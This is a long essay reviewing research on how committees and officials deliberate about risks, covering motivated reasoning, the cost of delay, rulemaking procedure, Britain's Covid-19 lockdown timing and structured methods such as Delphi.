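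They also asked every participant to spend about ten minutes researching the general topic beforehand. Half used whatever online sources they liked, and half used a website that links articles to their rebuttals. The two groups did equally well, and only 43% of answers were correct overall, compared with 41% in Kahan's original study. The comparison with Kahan's figure is rough because some participants had trouble getting the website to work and no group skipped the research. Still, more participants should have interpreted the table correctly if ten minutes of reading about both sides had prepared them well for it.

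Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters had argued that earlier replications failed because their samples were small or unrepresentative. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) addressed this objection by recruiting 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study. One of the original authors had confirmed that the sample would be representative enough. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

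People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate by the same amount whether the result was welcome or not. On gun control, the topic Kahan used, a welcome result helped less numerate people more. It raised accuracy by about 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and by only 2 points among the rest, although that difference was not statistically significant.

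Among replications before their own, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. Connor and colleagues had earlier listed four successes, including one by Kahan and Peters. The lists may differ because some experiments found the bias without finding that numeracy made it stronger. One such experiment, which Stagnaro and colleagues counted as mixed, was by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021), who had published their analysis plan in advance.

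*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) reports a later study of a danger that was both new and politically charged. In October 2020, the researchers showed 1,500 Americans similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Republicans and Democrats disagreed strongly about Covid-19 by then, and the researchers expected them to read the tables differently. They found no such difference, regardless of participants' numeracy.

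Participants in that study also let nonpartisan beliefs override the evidence. One table, meant to be politically neutral, compared how many Covid-19 and influenza patients had a dry cough. Whichever result the table showed, 86% of people said the cough was more common with Covid-19, presumably because they had heard so on the news.

The replications support part of Kahan's case. People seem to misread evidence more often when it goes against their side, though not on every topic. The evidence that the best reasoners are the most biased has not held up. A government that kept highly numerate people off expert panels for fear of bias would therefore lose accuracy without making the panels less biased.

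### Prior beliefs and bias

Kahan's experiments have a more basic difficulty. When a conservative reads that a gun ban reduced crime, the result threatens her group and also contradicts what she already believes about guns. People look harder at surprising results even when politics is not involved. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, argue that most experiments of this kind cannot separate the two explanations, because reversing the result changes both whether it threatens the reader's group and whether it contradicts her beliefs.

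The same objection applies to Kahan's experiment with the reflection test. Someone convinced by the evidence for climate change would expect open-minded people to be convinced by it too. If she hears that people who reject that evidence do better on a test of open-mindedness, she has good reason to doubt the test.

To find out whether people are biased, researchers need to know how far an unbiased person would change her mind. Tappin and colleagues designed a task that let them calculate this. In their first study, 501 Americans estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each answer, they saw a message reading TRUE or FALSE, which they knew had a two-thirds chance of being right. Later they judged all the statements again.

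A message that is right two-thirds of the time is twice as likely to read TRUE if the statement is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a person who sees TRUE should therefore double her odds:

new odds = 2 × old odds

Suppose one person gives a statement an 80% chance of being true (odds of 4 to 1) and another gives it 20% (odds of 1 to 4). Both then see evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the statement is true. They should move to odds of 8 to 1 and 1 to 2, or about 89% and 33%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 60 percentage points to 56. A committee may therefore still disagree after reading the same report even if every member is reasoning well.

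In two studies, Tappin and colleagues found that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test came closer to the correct answer. They found little evidence that high scorers leaned further towards conclusions that suited their party. But participants received a one-word message of known reliability, which is much simpler than the evidence officials see. Most arguments about a new technology come from people with a stake in it, and readers have to guess how far to trust them, which leaves more room for motivated reasoning.

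Prior beliefs do not explain the whole bias either. Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants in advance for their views on each topic. After controlling for those views, they found that a politically welcome result still raised accuracy by about 8 points, and a result that matched the participant's earlier view raised it by another 6. Participants also only had to say what a table showed, and an official can reasonably doubt a surprising finding and still report it correctly.

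Michael Stagnaro and Eran Amsalem (2025) tested directly whether learning more about an issue makes people more divided. They randomly assigned some of about a thousand Americans to study a large set of facts for and against gun control, and paid them a modest bonus for learning them. These participants learned facts on both sides and their views became more moderate, a change that was still detectable a month later. Learning about both sides therefore doesn't always divide people, even though the best-informed people in Kahan's surveys were the most divided. The bonus may have mattered, though, because it gave participants a reason to learn facts they disliked. Civil servants often have a similar reason because their jobs require them to summarize both sides fairly, which politicians' jobs seldom do.

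### Politicians with evidence they dislike

Most of the direct evidence on politicians comes from Danish city councils. Denmark has 2,445 councillors, nearly all from national parties. They decide whether public bodies or private companies should run local services, a question Danish parties have argued about for decades.

Martin Baekgaard and colleagues surveyed 954 Danish councillors in 2014. Councillors saw a table of how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools, and had to work out percentages to see which did better. When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters answered correctly, whatever their politics. When the schools were called public and private, and in a similar test about road maintenance, 84% to 98% of councillors answered correctly when the result best suited their views, but only 38% to 61% did when it least suited them. Ordinary Danes showed a similar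 bias about schools but not about roads.

The researchers expected councillors to give way if they saw enough evidence, so a third experiment varied the amount. Some councillors saw public and private centres' success rates in treating one type of injury, and others saw rates for three or five types, all favouring the same provider. When private centres did better, the gap in accuracy between councillors who most and least wanted that result grew from 28 points with one set of figures to 50 points with five. The gap also grew when public centres did better, but the change was not statistically significant.

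Adding evidence widened the gap in accuracy between councillors who liked the result and those who disliked it, mainly because the first group improved, from about 77% to 92%, while the second hardly changed. The added evidence did not clearly make anyone worse at reading it. Even so, a longer dossier might leave a council more divided, with one side better informed and the other as mistaken as before.

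Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan tested a more promising remedy. They told some people that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for discussion with someone who disagreed. The table compared two providers of care for the elderly, one public and one private, with satisfaction rates of 83% and 75%. The researchers estimated how often people would identify the better provider if the result suited their views as badly, or as well, as possible:

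| | Least welcome result | Most welcome result | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no argument required | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Councillors, argument required | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public, no argument required | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public, argument required | 47% | 81% | 34 |

Having to argue their case seems to have made the public less biased, although that result was only marginally significant on its own. It made councillors more biased, and the difference between the two groups was clear. This is the strongest evidence in the Danish studies for the view that deliberation entrenches existing beliefs, because the requirement made councillors worse at reading unwelcome evidence even though a similar one, in a separate experiment about schools, led them to spend 21% longer looking at the information.

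The effect came from councillors who had been in office for five years or more, while those elected the year before showed no such change. A general interest in politics does not seem to explain it, because the most politically interested members of the public became less biased when they had to give an argument. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn on the job to defend their positions because voters punish inconsistency. This fits the earlier research in which accountability helped people think critically only if they had not already committed themselves.

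In their written arguments, experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them and to raise other matters, such as fairness or staff training, when they did not. Some may have understood the table and thought that satisfaction was a poor measure of care, which would be reasonable if they had held that view just as firmly when the figures supported their side.

### Officials and aid staff

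Civil servants can also misread data on political questions, even though they have no voters to please and many have a duty to be impartial. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. They reused Kahan's numbers, replacing gun control with the minimum wage. When the table was about a skin cream, 65% read it correctly, but only 45%, worse than guessing, did so when it was about whether a higher minimum wage had raised the incomes of the poor.

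Ideology explains only part of the 20-point difference between the two topics. Staff with the strongest views on inequality were about 6 or 7 points less likely than neutral colleagues to correctly read a table that contradicted their views. The minimum-wage question was also more complicated, with details about local government reform and the movement of capital, and some staff may have found it harder to follow.

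Banuri and colleagues then tested whether discussion would help, at an annual retreat for the department's economists. In the morning, 81 of them answered the minimum-wage question alone. In the afternoon, they answered it again in 39 randomly chosen pairs, after a brief discussion. Accuracy rose by 12%. The researchers acknowledge that the economists might have improved anyway, since they had already seen the problem. The study had no group that answered twice without discussion, so it could not rule this out.

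Even if discussion caused the whole rise, it was smaller than one might expect. Suppose each economist has a probability *p* of being right alone, and anyone who is right always convinces a partner who is wrong. A pair then fails only if both are wrong, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − *p*)² = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)

If every economist who could read the table alone persuaded a partner who could not, working in pairs would raise the share of correct answers by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who could read it alone. That gain would be 25 percentage points if *p* were 50%, and more than 12 points for any *p* between about 14% and 86%. So some economists who had the right answer probably failed to persuade their partners, or did not try.

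The retreat also included a problem with no right answer. A disease is about to infect 12,000 people, and the authorities must choose between two treatments. One will certainly save 4,000, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In the original survey, 22% of staff chose the gamble. When the researchers described the same outcomes as deaths, with 8,000 certain to die under the first treatment, 65% chose the gamble. The effect was smaller among the economists at the retreat, and talking in pairs did not reduce it.

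Banuri and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the type of problem. One person can show another the right way to read a table, but nobody can prove how much risk to take with other people's lives. Decisions about new technologies usually involve both types of problem. Colleagues might help an official see that she has misread a safety test, but they may not reduce the effect of a report's wording on her willingness to take risks.

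In two more recent experiments on public officials, Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2025) found only limited support for motivated reasoning (*Public officials’ motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*). Officials read policy information no less accurately when the issue was politically prominent.

In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and colleagues describe a test of 232 elected local policymakers in the United States, including mayors and school board members. They showed each official strong or weak evidence on policies such as rent control, cash payments to people on low incomes and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence came from several large studies, and weak evidence came from anecdotes or a single small study. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while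 weak evidence barely changed it.

Ideology had some effect, as conservative officials found even the strong evidence for cash payments less convincing. But the experiment suggests that politicians can change their minds about a policy when the research is good, at least on local issues that attract little national attention. It does not contradict the Danish results, because those councillors had to judge which side of an old party dispute the evidence favoured, and the ones who became more biased had to prepare to argue about it. The American officials could change their minds in private, and nobody asked them to defend their answers.

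### Risks that are not yet partisan

Political parties usually haven't taken positions on a newly discovered risk, so the people deciding about it have no party position to defend. But they have opinions about business, regulation and technology in general, and the nanotechnology experiment suggests that these are enough to divide them. This kind of disagreement should be easier to resolve than a partisan one, because people who rely on general attitudes for lack of better information can change their minds when they learn more without being disloyal to their party.

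John Gastil, one of the nanotechnology researchers, told the Nanotechnology Project that attitudes toward nanotechnology might still divide, as they had over nuclear power and climate change, if it gained a higher profile. Even old and familiar questions can become partisan. In 2013 Kahan cited the benefits of adding fluoride to drinking water as a fact that did not divide Americans by ideology. In 2025 Utah and Florida, both with Republican governors and legislatures, banned the practice. Divisions can also fade. Kahan points out that health campaigns removed much of the social meaning that had led some groups of smokers to dismiss warnings about cigarettes.

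A technology can have a high profile for years before people take firm positions on it, and they may do so sooner on some questions than on others. Legislators might take party positions on whether to restrict AI companies while having no stake in whether a particular safeguard works. Longer deliberation about the safeguard should be fairly safe, especially if officials can compare their readings of the data before anyone announces a position. But a series of public hearings on restricting AI companies, in which experienced politicians defend their records, could leave those politicians more biased than when they began.

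Decision-makers can also engage in motivated reasoning for financial rather than political reasons. An executive whose company has spent billions on a system has a strong reason to want it to be safe, and she may scrutinise alarming tests more closely than reassuring ones. None of these experiments tested people with money at stake in the answer, but checking only unwelcome results would do as much damage in a company as in a council. A rule that staff must check both kinds of result equally carefully would address this problem more directly than extra time would.

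If deliberation works best before people have taken sides, governments have a reason to begin it early, when they know least about the technology. If they wait for better evidence, legislators may already have committed to positions that make that evidence harder to accept.

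## The case that deliberation takes too long

Even governments that start deliberating early may decide too late, and a better judgement may not be worth the delay. A technology can hurt people while officials confer, and it becomes harder to change as it spreads. A body that can always ask for more evidence may also never decide, a problem known as analysis paralysis.

### How time runs out

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, set out the Collingridge dilemma in 1980. A government can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but can't yet foresee which changes will be needed. By the time the harms are obvious, change has become slow and expensive. When cars were rare, a city could have planned its streets and suburbs so that few people needed a car. But nobody knew then how much smog and congestion cars would cause, and by the time people did, millions lived in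 houses they could reach only by car.

Powerful companies can worsen the dilemma by lobbying, but it would exist without them because ordinary users also adapt to a technology. A firm that rebuilds its accounts department around an AI system may lose the staff who knew the old method. An order to stop using the system would then cost the firm far more than it would have before the change.

Collingridge expected governments to go on making mistakes about new technologies, and he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised them to prefer options they could correct quickly and cheaply. If he was right, a committee may do more good by working out how to reverse a decision than by spending the same time on whether it is correct.

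A simpler cause of analysis paralysis is that almost any study will improve an official's estimate a little, and she is more likely to be blamed for a bad decision than for commissioning research. Each request for more evidence therefore looks reasonable by itself. Companies that profit from delay can exploit this, as tobacco firms did when they spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking caused cancer. The official should ask whether a better estimate is worth the harm that will occur while she waits for it, which is a much stricter test than whether the study would be informative.

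### When waiting is worth the cost

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published what became a standard argument for waiting. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when the development can't be undone. If people may learn more about the land's value, preserving it for now lets them use that knowledge to decide whether to develop it later. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping this choice open is worth something even to a person who doesn't mind taking risks.

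The same reasoning applies to a company that could publish the weights of an AI model, which it can't recall afterwards. Suppose publication has a 0.7 probability of doing good worth 10 and a 0.3 probability of doing harm worth 20. The expected value of publishing now is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

This is positive, so the company might go ahead. But suppose that a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is harmful, at the price of 2 in lost benefits if it is not. The company would then publish only a harmless model, and the expected value of waiting is

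0.7 × 8 = 5.6

Waiting is much better here only because publication is irreversible and the tests are informative. If the company could withdraw a harmful model after a year, limiting the harm to 3, publishing at once would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1, and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the tests revealed nothing. The value that Arrow and Fisher identified comes from learning, so a committee gains none of it by repeating its opening arguments for a year.

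Waiting for more evidence has opposite effects depending on what is delayed. When a regulator delays a new drug, nobody suffers its side effects, but patients who need it go without. Farm workers go on breathing a pesticide already in use while a regulator delays restricting it. Arrow and Fisher's argument is a reason to delay publishing model weights, but not to delay a rule that requires companies to test models before they publish them.

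Safeguards can be hard to reverse too. A country that shuts its nuclear power stations and lets its engineers disperse will struggle to reopen the stations if it later decides the risk was acceptable.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how accuracy and delay trade off. A panel must decide whether to require a safeguard against a danger that has a 30% chance of being real. Missing a real danger causes a loss of 100, and requiring an unneeded safeguard causes a loss of 20. If the danger is real, each month without a safeguard adds a loss of 4. The panel would be right 70% of the time if it decided at once, 80% after 3 months and 85% after 12, whether or not the danger is real.

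If *a* is the panel's accuracy and *t* is the number of months it takes, its expected loss is

(1 − *a*) × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20) + 0.3 × 4 × *t* = 44(1 − *a*) + 1.2*t*

The first part is the cost of mistakes and the second is the harm done while the panel deliberates.

Now suppose the panel can impose an interim safeguard, a temporary measure that stays in force until it decides. The measure prevents all of the monthly harm if the danger is real, and costs 1 a month if it is not. The expected loss becomes

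44(1 − *a*) + 0.7*t*

| Time of decision | Accuracy | Loss from mistakes | Total loss, no interim safeguard | Total loss, interim safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 70% | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| After 3 months | 80% | 8.8 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| After 12 months | 85% | 6.6 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

Three months of deliberation is narrowly worthwhile without an interim safeguard and clearly worthwhile with one, but twelve months is too long in either case. During the first three months, greater accuracy reduces losses by about 1.5 a month, while delay increases them by 1.2. Over the next nine months, greater accuracy reduces losses by only 0.24 a month, while delay increases them as much as before. A panel that considered only its own accuracy would keep deliberating because its accuracy would still be rising.

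Requiring the permanent safeguard on the first day, without deliberation, would have an expected loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14. That is lower than the expected loss from a year of careful deliberation, even with an interim safeguard.

The ranking depends on the numbers. Without an interim safeguard, the panel should decide at once if the monthly harm is above about 4.9, and should take the full year only if it is below about 0.8. It should also decide at once if the danger is more likely than not to be real, because waiting would then lead to the monthly harm too often. An interim safeguard that prevented only half the monthly harm would not be worth having, because it would prevent an average loss of 0.6 a month but impose a loss of 0.7.

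A poor interim safeguard may also give people false confidence that they have time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second aircraft crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Regulators then grounded the fleet, which was far more expensive but worked. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

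Faster learning would help as much as any safeguard. If the panel could reach 85% accuracy in three months, its expected total loss would be 10.2 even with no interim measure, which is lower than any total in the table. The case against deliberation therefore depends heavily on whether deliberation has to be slow.

### Are committees and procedures slow?

The economist Alan Blinder served on the committee that sets American interest rates and came away thinking committees are slow to change course. He and John Morgan tested this in two experiments, reported in *Are two heads better than one?*, in which students made the same kinds of decisions alone and in groups of five.

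In one experiment, students working alone or in groups drew balls from a computerised urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At some unknown point the mixture changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to say which. They gained 60 points for a correct answer and lost a point for each ball they drew after the change. Groups took 6.6 draws after the change to decide and individuals took 6.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Groups were right 89% of the time and individuals 84%.

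In the other experiment, students who had taken a course in macroeconomics set interest rates for a simulated economy after an unannounced shock. Groups responded after 2.3 simulated quarters and individuals after 2.45, and the difference was again not significant. Students' first rate change was in the wrong direction 15.7% of the time when they played alone and 9.5% of the time when they played in groups. Groups that had to be unanimous were no slower overall than those that decided by majority, because once three or four members agreed, the rest usually gave in.

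Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how much information people waited for. They were fairly sure that groups spent longer in discussion than individuals spent deciding, though they did not time either. The extra time hardly matters for many policy decisions. A central bank, for example, gets new employment figures once a month and can discuss them in an afternoon, so its main delay comes from deciding to wait for another month's figures. Groups in these experiments were no more inclined to wait than individuals.

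The students also knew how much each extra draw would lower their score, and all five members of a group earned the same score. A panel on a new technology rarely has a figure for what is lost by waiting, and a member whose employer would lose money from a decision has a reason to ask for another meeting. Groups can also decide too early, and Blinder and Morgan thought their students tended to do so. *Committees Versus Individuals*, a similar study at the London School of Economics, concludes from earlier research that groups should do at least as well as their average member if they do not agree too easily or too fast. It cites experiments from 1971 in which the groups that disagreed most at the start often did best on complex tasks.

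Governments add many steps to deliberation. A US federal agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its response. The White House may review the rule, and a court may send it back. Many legal scholars believe these requirements have "ossified" rule-making, so that agencies either take years to act or stop trying.

Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested whether procedural constraints slow federal rulemaking, using data on every active rule-writing federal agency from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies issued many rules, relatively quickly. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect might fade or reverse as a proposal got older. This may be because agencies that expect close scrutiny do more work before they publish a proposal. In that case, procedure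 would have moved some of the delay to an earlier stage, where it is harder to measure.

The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) notes that these results sharply contradict the usual view among legal scholars. A review in Jotwell mentions two earlier studies with similar results. A 1992 study of 150 environmental rules found barely any association between White House review and how long a rule took, and a 2000 study of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back concluded that these decisions did not significantly impede the agencies' goals.

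Yackee and Yackee (2012) extended the analysis back to 1950 in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* later objected that they had no standard for how long is too long, and proposed using the deadlines Congress writes into laws, which agencies rarely meet. That is a fair point about whether rules arrive on time, but missed deadlines don't show that procedure is to blame, because an agency can also miss a deadline when it has too few staff or when Congress was unrealistic.

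The effect of procedure on how long rulemaking takes is hard to separate from the effect of a difficult subject. According to Legal Planet's *The slow pace of rulemaking* (2016), rules for which an agency first publishes an advance notice take more than four years on average, and economically significant rules that also require an analysis of their effects on small organisations take almost five. The extra steps may slow these rules down, or agencies may use them mainly for rules that are already complicated or contentious. A study of proposed rules also leaves out those that agencies abandoned before proposing them.

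So American procedure does not seem to paralyse agencies in general, but "relatively quickly" means quickly compared with other rules. A rule that takes four years may be prompt for workplace safety and still arrive too late for a technology that changes every few months.

### Britain's late decisions on Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report of November 2025 describes the harm delay can do when a danger grows quickly. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Baroness Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". By then, governments knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. They also knew that the system for testing and contact tracing was inadequate, but they did not speed up their response.

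The estimate of about 23,000 avoidable deaths in England comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The researchers modelled how the virus spread through the community, care homes and hospitals, fitted the model to records of deaths, admissions and tests, and then simulated the epidemic with different lockdown dates. With the lockdown on 23 March, the actual date, the model gave 48,600 deaths by 1 July 2020. It gave 25,600 deaths (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400) with a lockdown a week earlier and 132,800 with one a week later.

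In the worked example, each month of delay did the same harm, but in a growing epidemic each week of delay does more harm than the last because more infected people can pass the virus on. When the lockdown started therefore mattered more than when it ended. Knock and colleagues estimated that keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by early December, around a third as many as starting it one week sooner. They also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions.

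*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a different model to simulate starting both voluntary distancing and the lockdown a week earlier. The simulation gives about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and a full lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. If that is roughly right, acting sooner would have reduced both deaths and disruption.

The Inquiry's summary said that modelling had "established" the figure of 23,000. Humpherson (2026) raised this with the Inquiry on behalf of the UK's statistics regulator in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The Inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that the word was too definitive. But he stood by the conclusion that lockdown should have come a week earlier, which he said rested on all the evidence before the Inquiry.

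*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) poses a more serious challenge. It uses the dates of deaths to estimate when people caught the virus. By this estimate, new infections in England were already falling before 23 March. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started gave a similar result. The paper's objection to Knock and colleagues' model is that it let the transmission rate change direction only at a few chosen dates, mostly dates of government action. When other researchers refitted the model without that restriction, infections peaked before the lockdown.

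If the paper is right, voluntary measures and people's own caution turned the first wave around, and 23,000 is a poor estimate of what an earlier compulsory order would have achieved. Acting sooner would still have been better, since the milder measures would have prevented more deaths if they had started when fewer people were infected. The paper also argues, in effect, that officials deliberated too little, because they put far less effort into estimating the harm lockdowns would do than the infections they would prevent.

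The Inquiry does not describe ministers who talked for too long, either. Testing was so limited that nobody knew how far the virus had spread, and the Department of Health had given misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. BBC News reports that, according to the Inquiry, attempts to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon them and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization.

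The UK's four governments organised their decisions differently, which allows a rough test of whether discussion slowed them down. In autumn 2020 the Welsh Cabinet was fully involved and mostly decided by consensus. It received advice on 5 October that further restrictions were needed, but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. In Scotland, where a small group of ministers held authority, the government quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. This comparison seems to favour deciding with fewer people, but the UK government also often bypassed its Cabinet and was not prompt. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that it imposed weak restrictions despite warnings.

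Covid-19 is a limited analogy for technological risk. A virus spreads on its own, while a government can often order a company to stop selling a product. Ministers also got feedback on Covid-19 within weeks, from hospital admissions. The effects of a new chemical may take decades to appear, and restricting it a week later would make little difference. The analogy is closest for things that people can copy freely and quickly, such as malicious software.

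### False alarms and delayed benefits

If governments acted on every early warning, they would sometimes restrict harmless technologies. How much evidence they should demand before acting depends partly on how often that has happened. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume collection of historical cases, consists mostly of false negatives, in which people had warnings and failed to act. In the best-known case, a British factory inspector reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos in general use until 1999.

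The agency also looked for false positives, meaning precautions that later proved unnecessary. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, it found none strong enough to include in the first volume, though it suggested the Millennium Bug for later study. For the second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, according to a review in Irish Environment. They concluded that only four were genuine false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question, and in some the government had never acted on the alarm.

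Critics of regulation therefore seem to have exaggerated their list of false alarms. But the count doesn't show that 4 in 88 of all precautions are needless, because Hansen and Tickner reviewed only those that had been called false alarms. Needless precautions can go unnoticed, because once a government bans a harmless chemical, companies stop making it and researchers have little reason to keep studying it. The count also depends on how much evidence of safety the reviewers require before they call an alarm false.

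The count also leaves out most of what people lose when a useful product arrives late. Golden Rice is the most famous example. Its inventors modified rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The inventors announced the rice in 2000, but two decades later hardly any farmers were growing it.

In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India alone had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay over roughly a decade. They also reversed Arrow and Fisher's reasoning and estimated that the feared costs of approval would have to be at least $199 million a year to justify waiting so long.

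Both figures depend on the assumption that the rice was ready. The 2000 version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one came only in 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied rice growing in the Philippines, argued in 2016 that opponents of genetic modification were not the main cause of the delay. Breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as much as the rice farmers already grew. Wesseler and Zilberman also had to assume how many families would eat the rice, and supplements can treat the same deficiency. Their estimate is better read as the loss from not having a finished product than as the loss from deliberation. Regulators and courts later added some delay. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021, and an appeals court revoked the permit in 2024.

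Even if the true figure is a tenth of the estimate, keeping a useful technology off the market as an interim safeguard can cause large losses. In the worked example, the interim measure caused a loss of 1 a month if the danger was not real. If that loss were more than about 2.1 a month, three months of deliberation would be worse than an immediate decision. An official who suspends a medicine or a crop while she investigates should therefore work faster than one who has only asked a company to run extra tests.

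### Agreeing in advance when to act

Officials can avoid part of this trade-off by deliberating before they need to decide. While the danger is small or hypothetical, they can take their time to agree what measurement would lead them to act, what they would do, who would do it and for how long. If the danger grows, they only have to check whether it has reached the agreed level, called a trigger. Agreeing beforehand also makes motivated reasoning harder, because people have to say what evidence would persuade them before they know which side it will favour.

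In 1976, the American government began vaccinating people against swine flu without first agreeing on a trigger. After an outbreak at an American army base, officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Russell Alexander, a member of the government's vaccine panel, had asked his colleagues what new evidence would change their minds, but they never settled on an answer. The epidemic did not arrive, but the government vaccinated more than 40 million people before ending the program in December, after reports linked the vaccine to a form of paralysis. Manufacturers needed an order early in the year, but the government could have waited to vaccinate people until an outbreak appeared somewhere else.

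In 2020, British regulators reviewed data from the Covid-19 vaccine trials as it came in, while the government bought doses that might have turned out to be useless. In December the UK became the first country to start a vaccination programme. The regulators still examined the evidence, but they had done much of the work before the final results arrived.

Hallett thinks ministers should have prepared for restrictions in the same way, with plans for imposing and lifting them from the outset. She adds that if the milder measures of 16 March had come earlier, ministers would at least have had time to see whether they worked before deciding on a lockdown. Starting a mild measure early can therefore provide evidence for a harder decision later. Research moratoriums are also meant to gain time, by stopping the risky work itself.

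Triggers fail if they depend on the wrong measurement. People who died in the first wave of Covid-19 had typically caught the virus about 23 days earlier. If daily infections double every four days, they will have grown more than fiftyfold in that time, before a government that waits for a certain number of deaths acts. For a new technology, choosing what to measure may be the hardest part, and a trigger that suited last year's products may miss this year's. A company may also learn to keep its product just below the agreed level.

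A trigger also has to be binding. The Welsh government had clear advice on 5 October and took 18 days to follow it. One remedy is to make the safeguard start automatically unless ministers vote to stop it, so that a minister who wants to wait has to justify the delay.

Interim safeguards also need an end date, because people who are content with a temporary measure have little reason to finish deliberating. But if the measure expires automatically, it ends whenever decision-makers can't agree to renew it. Northern Ireland's divided ministers extended their autumn restrictions for a week, let them lapse for a week and then brought them back for two. The gap was associated with a 25% rise in cases. Where a lapse would do more harm than a few more weeks of precaution, the safeguard should by default stay in force past its review date until somebody decides to end it.

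## The case that procedure matters more than amount

On the procedural view, the rules a group follows matter more than how long it talks. One such rule is a trigger, which sets when to decide. Others govern who speaks first, whether people attach their names to their estimates, and how the group combines members' views. If a chair gives her opinion first and everybody agrees with her, a second meeting will probably repeat the first. An hour may be enough for members to find out where they disagree and why if they write down their estimates before anyone speaks.

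Suppose a government asks five advisers how likely it is that criminals will use a new AI system in a serious cyberattack within two years. In an ordinary meeting, the others may adjust their estimates to match the first speaker's. Writing down estimates privately before the discussion prevents this. Junior advisers may defer to the most senior person, which is harder to do when estimates are anonymous. An adviser with a doubt may keep quiet if everyone else seems sure, so a facilitator can show the group the range of its estimates and ask the people with the highest and lowest to explain their reasons. A chair who wants a unanimous report may wear down the last dissenter, but a group that averages its members' final estimates doesn't need unanimity.

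More time does little to correct these failures. A longer meeting gives the senior person more time to talk, and it makes holding out more unpleasant for a dissenter when everyone else wants to finish.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same questionnaire, which they answer separately. The facilitator then sends them an anonymous summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons given, and asks them to reconsider. After a few rounds, when the answers have stopped changing much, the facilitator reports the median or average.

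In one early Delphi exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American arms production by a set amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. McKiernan (2007) notes that forecasters first used Delphi to forecast automation, space travel and weapons about 30 years ahead, so it began as a way to judge technologies without a track record.

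The bomb estimates converged, but nobody could check whether they had converged on the right number. Hanea, McBride and colleagues warn in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that convergence does not necessarily bring accuracy, and that people need to see each other's reasons as well as numbers. Because the experts never meet, they also depend on the facilitator to pass on important information, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out. They may interpret a badly worded question differently and never find out.

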